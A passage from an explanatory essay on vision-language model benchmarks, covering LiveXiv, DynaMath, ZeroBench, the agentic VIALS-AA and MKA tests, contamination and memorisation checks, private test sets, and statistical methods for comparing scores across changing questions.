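4. Claude Sonnet checks each remaining answer against the image, and the program discards those it disagrees with.

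The first version has 16,328 multiple-choice questions from 250 papers in ten fields, and the researchers planned to add a similar number every month. The automatic checks are imperfect. In a small manual review, the fourth step reduced the share of wrong answer keys by only 38.5% and also removed about 6% of the valid questions.

The table compares the models' LiveXiv scores with the average of their published scores on AI2D, ChartQA and DocVQA. The last column uses the average of the two LiveXiv scores.

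| Model | Three older tests | LiveXiv, figures | LiveXiv, tables | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 93.6% | 75.4% | 83.5% | 14.1 |
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 60.3% | 54.5% | 33.5 |
| Qwen2-VL | 86.8% | 66.6% | 62.1% | 22.5 |
| InternVL2-8B | 86.2% | 62.3% | 60.2% | 25.0 |
| InternLM-XComposer2.5-7B | 84.9% | 48.1% | 42.1% | 39.8 |
| InternLM-XComposer2-4KHD-7B | 84.0% | 37.7% | 41.5% | 44.4 |
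| Phi-3-vision | 78.2% | 58.7% | 51.8% | 23.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 76.8% | 50.0% | 50.2% | 26.7 |

Every model scored lower on LiveXiv's new questions than on the older tests, but this is weak evidence of memorization, because a figure from a biology paper is harder to read than a typical school diagram. Comparing the size of the drop across models is more informative. Phi-3-vision was almost seven points behind InternLM-XComposer2.5 on the older tests but ten points ahead of it on LiveXiv.

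Shabtay and colleagues see such changes as a sign of possible contamination in the older tests. Training on the official ChartQA and DocVQA questions would have a similar effect, and so would trouble with LiveXiv's single-letter answer format. GPT-4o's steep fall is a reason not to read too much into any one result. Its score stayed low when the researchers tried other prompts, image resolutions and settings.

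Claude Sonnet's lead may also be biased, because Claude had removed the questions on which it disagreed with the answer key. But the scores and ranking barely changed when the researchers swapped the roles, so that Claude wrote the questions and GPT-4o checked them, which makes a large bias unlikely.

The same process can also produce a better test of memorisation. Shabtay and colleagues made one version from papers more than ten years old, mainly to check whether their method of estimating scores worked on very different material. A model that had memorised figures from old papers should have a higher score on that version, relative to its score on the new one, than models that hadn't. But the questions in both versions would be new, so this comparison could not detect memorised questions and answers.

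LiveXiv's questions don't stay fresh, because the researchers publish each version online and a model trained later may have seen both the papers and the questions. A 2024 version is still useful in 2026, but only as an ordinary public benchmark.

### Items that a program writes or alters

*DynaMath* (2024) uses programs to generate new mathematics questions with new pictures. For example, a question might be where a straight line and a parabola cross. The program draws both with random coefficients and calculates the answer, so each run produces a different graph and answer. Once the program is written, each extra item takes almost no work, and the answer key is right unless the program has a bug.

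GPT-5.2 has two published DynaMath scores, 86.8% and 70.1%. If they differ because only the second requires the model to get every variant of a problem right, then the model mostly fails the same problems each time. If its errors were independent, requiring three correct variants would lower 86.8% to 65%, and requiring more would lower it further.

Changing the numbers in a problem prevents a model from passing with a memorised answer, but it can still pass with a memorised method. A developer can write similar programs to generate thousands of line-and-parabola problems and train a model on them. The model will then do well on new variants but may still fail on problems in an unfamiliar form. Success on generated variants is therefore good evidence that a model can solve a type of problem, but weaker evidence that it can reason about diagrams in general.

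*Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation with Flexible Complexity by Vision-Language Bootstrapping* (2024) starts from existing benchmarks instead. It changes the image, the question or both to imitate the different ways people look at a picture and phrase a request. Fixed rules and a judge check that each new version remains consistent with the original. The old answer key therefore remains usable, but a model that has memorised the content of a correct answer can still rely on that memory. Park and colleagues test memory more strictly by altering photographs so that a different answer becomes correct.

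The method can change how hard the items are, so a fall in accuracy suggests contamination only when the new items are no harder than the originals.

### ZeroBench after a year and a half

ZeroBench consists of 100 handmade visual puzzles, hard enough that the leading models of early 2025 scored at or near zero. Good scores on older tests evidently didn't carry over to these puzzles.

By July 2026, models had made clear progress. Kimi, a Chinese developer, published the following scores when it launched its Kimi K3 model. Each model had five tries at every ZeroBench puzzle and got credit if at least one was right.

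| Model | MMMU-Pro | MathVision | ZeroBench | ZeroBench with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 81.2% | 94.8% | 23% | 46% |
| Kimi K3 | 81.6% | 94.3% | 23% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.2% | 92.2% | 22% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 95.8% | 17% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 86.7% | 17% | 34% |

GPT-5.6 Sol leads on both of the older tests and is joint last on ZeroBench without tools. But ZeroBench has only 100 puzzles, so a six-point gap is about one standard error, and the order could be due to chance.

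Python adds 17 to 23 points, roughly doubling the scores, so part of the rise from zero to 46% comes from better use of tools. The 23% score without tools better measures the models' own visual perception and reasoning.

Allowing five tries per puzzle also makes the scores look better than what a user would experience. If every puzzle were equally hard for the model, a 23% chance of at least one success in five tries would mean 5% accuracy on a single try. If the model always solved the same 23% of puzzles and never solved the rest, its accuracy on a single try would be 23%. The true figure must lie between the two.

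### Agents that can enlarge and measure the image

New tests often run the model as an agent, which can take many steps and use tools to complete a task. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) contains 161 questions about scientific images, adapted from a benchmark by the company Handshake AI. Models can run code and inspect the images. Each model attempts every question three times and gets credit only if all three answers are right.

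On 6 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 64% (103 of 161 tasks), followed by GPT-6 Astra with 101 tasks. The leading score has a margin of error of about seven points in each direction, so Claude Opus 5.5 (61%), Claude Sonnet 5.5 (60%) and GPT-6.1 Sol (59%) may be just as good.

A single answer can involve many abilities. In one task, the image shows a gel on which proteins form spots at heights that depend on their molecular weight. The model must find spot 22 and estimate the protein's weight from the scale at the side. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image once and gave the right range, 40 to 50 kilodaltons. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got the same answer by measuring the scale and calculating the weight at the spot's height. Grok 4.7 viewed the image 20 times and drew guide lines on it but still answered 50 to 70, apparently because it had measured the printed label instead of the faint spot beside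 it.

A correct answer here requires some knowledge of biology and enough visual ability to find the spot, and coding skill can help with the rest. Artificial Analysis discusses models that interpret the images without built-in vision, presumably by analysing the pixels with code. The total score can't show whether a model failed to see something, didn't know what it meant or measured it incorrectly, but the records of each step can, as they did for Grok.

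Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra both solve about three quarters of the tasks at least once, but Kimi K3.1 Pro solves only 45% in all three attempts, compared with 63% for GPT-6 Astra. Under ZeroBench's more generous rule, the two would score almost the same.

The second test, Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026), goes further beyond simple questions about a picture. Google DeepMind built its 200 private tasks, which come from ten industries. The agent receives files such as architectural drawings, engineering schematics or clinical scans, and produces a report, spreadsheet, slide deck or marked-up image. It can take up to 250 steps and use code, an image viewer and the web.

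Experts wrote roughly 70 weighted criteria for each task and divided them into basic checks, which any competent model should pass, and harder ones. The headline score is the weighted share of the harder criteria that a model meets. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 57% in November 2026, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 54% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 53%. These percentages are not task completion rates, and they would almost certainly be higher if the basic checks counted.

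Planning, professional knowledge and document writing all affect the score. Artificial Analysis says the images are necessary to complete the tasks, which seems plausible for a floor plan or a scan. But a model can read a floor plan correctly and still lose points for a badly organised spreadsheet. Running the same tasks with accurate written descriptions instead of images would help show how many of the lost points are due to vision.

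The two tests also differ greatly in cost. The totals below are rough estimates based on the published cost per task and exclude grading.

| Test | Model | Cost per task | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIALS-AA (three runs) | GPT-6 Luna | $0.02 | $10 |
| VIALS-AA (three runs) | Grok 4.7 | $1.77 | $855 |
| MKA (one run) | GPT-6.1 Sol | $1.11 | $222 |
| MKA (one run) | Gemini 4 Carbon | $6.29 | $1,258 |
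| MKA (one run) | Claude Fable 5.2 | $31.97 | $6,394 |

A university group could afford to run VIALS-AA on most models, but testing several expensive models on MKA, with repeated runs to measure reliability, would cost tens of thousands of dollars.

### What privacy protects against

Crawlers can't collect test questions that aren't on the web, so keeping them private should slow contamination. Akhtar and colleagues found no detectable benefit among text benchmarks, but their comparison included only four private ones. Privacy also doesn't prevent shortcuts, since the text-only model that beat radiologists on ReXVQA was tested on private questions.

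Testing a commercial model also exposes the items, because the model usually runs on its developer's servers and the tester has to send every question and image there. The results for VIALS-AA include models from 12 developers. A contract can bar a developer from keeping the items or training on them, but outsiders can't check whether the developer complies. The answer key is safer, since the tester normally doesn't have to share it.

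In MKA, the tester has to send even the grading criteria outside its own systems, because an OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, grades the work. Agents that search the web may also include details of a private task in their queries. A tester can avoid some of these risks by running open-weight models on its own computers.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Neuhaus and Hein could correct POPE only because they had access to the photographs and the answer key. For MKA, outsiders have to trust that about 14,000 criteria are correct and that GPT-6 Luna applies them properly. GPT-6 Luna is also on the leaderboard and may score its own answers too highly. There is no sign that such bias decided the top three places, since no OpenAI model is among them.

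Google DeepMind has a conflict of interest too, because it built MKA and its models compete on it. Its developers could prepare a model for this kind of work without using the test items. The concern is reduced because an independent company runs the test and an Anthropic model ranked first.

Publishing a few examples lets outsiders judge what a test is like, but it also exposes those items. The launch article for VIALS-AA shows five of the 161 tasks, along with the answer to the one about a gel. Those five are only 3% of the test, and they make the meaning of the score much clearer.

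Recht and colleagues describe a design in which a benchmark's creators collect more items than they need, divide them at random, publish one part and hide the other for several years. The two parts are equally hard apart from chance, so a model that does clearly better on the public part has probably gained because that part was public. Recht and colleagues knew of no such hidden set for ImageNet or CIFAR-10, but the "test-reserve" part of the first VQA benchmark worked in a similar way.

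The hidden part has to be large for the comparison to detect memorisation. With 1,000 items in each part and a true accuracy of 50%, the public score must be about 4.4 points higher than the hidden score for the difference to be statistically significant, and a model would have to memorise about 9% of the public items to gain that much. At a true accuracy of 90%, the threshold is only 2.6 points, but the model would have to memorise 26% of the public items to reach it, because it would already answer most of them correctly. The comparison is therefore least sensitive for nearly saturated benchmarks, where people most want to know whether the scores are real.

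### Comparing scores when the questions change

A test that changes every month can't show by itself whether models have improved. If the best score rises from 60% to 65%, the new questions may be easier. The safest remedy is to retest the old models on the new questions, but this soon becomes expensive, and some commercial models are no longer available.

Shabtay and colleagues estimate the missing scores with a method from school testing. They assume that the probability of a right answer depends only on the model's skill θ and the question's difficulty β:

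P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

Suppose the questions within each version are all equally hard. Model A scored 70% on the old version and model B scored 60%. The tester runs only B on the new version, and it scores 50%, so the new questions must be harder. The formula applies the same increase in difficulty to A and predicts a score of 61%.

The researchers choose three to five models whose answers best indicate how hard the new questions are. Running only these models cuts the number of runs by about 75% to 85% in a comparison of up to 19 models, and the estimated scores were close to the real ones.

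However, the estimates rely on a model being equally skilled on old and new questions, and contamination would make that untrue. If A had memorised part of the old version, the method would count this as skill and predict too high a score on the new one. Fresh questions reveal inflated scores only for models tested on them.

### How much of an old lead survives?

LiveXiv allows a rough answer, because 14 of its models have published scores on all three older tests, giving 91 pairs to compare. In all 51 pairs where one model led by at least ten points on the older tests, that model also scored higher on LiveXiv. The order reversed in 14 of the other 40 pairs, and eight of those reversals involved the two InternLM-XComposer models. Many pairs share a model, so they are not independent evidence, but the pattern suggests that large leads carry over to new material, while small ones often don't.

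The rank correlation between the older tests and LiveXiv is 0.85 across all 14 models, but only 0.61 among the ten that did best on the older tests. Removing weak items, as MMGist did, left the order almost unchanged, so new subject matter and a new question format evidently change a ranking more.

Absolute scores carry over much less well. A model that scores 95% on MathVision may solve 17% or 23% of ZeroBench's puzzles, and nobody could have predicted its ZeroBench score from its MathVision score. The gap doesn't show that the 95% is inflated, because the two tests measure different things.

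Commercial models look better in the few comparisons where the old and new items are close to equal in difficulty. Claude Mythos Preview did no worse on Anthropic's rewritten CharXiv questions than on the originals. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash also did no worse on Park and colleagues' altered photographs than on the originals, though the altered ones were somewhat easier. Neither comparison shows any sign that memory accounts for much of these models' scores on these tests. Nobody has published a similar comparison for most of the benchmarks on which models now score above 90%.
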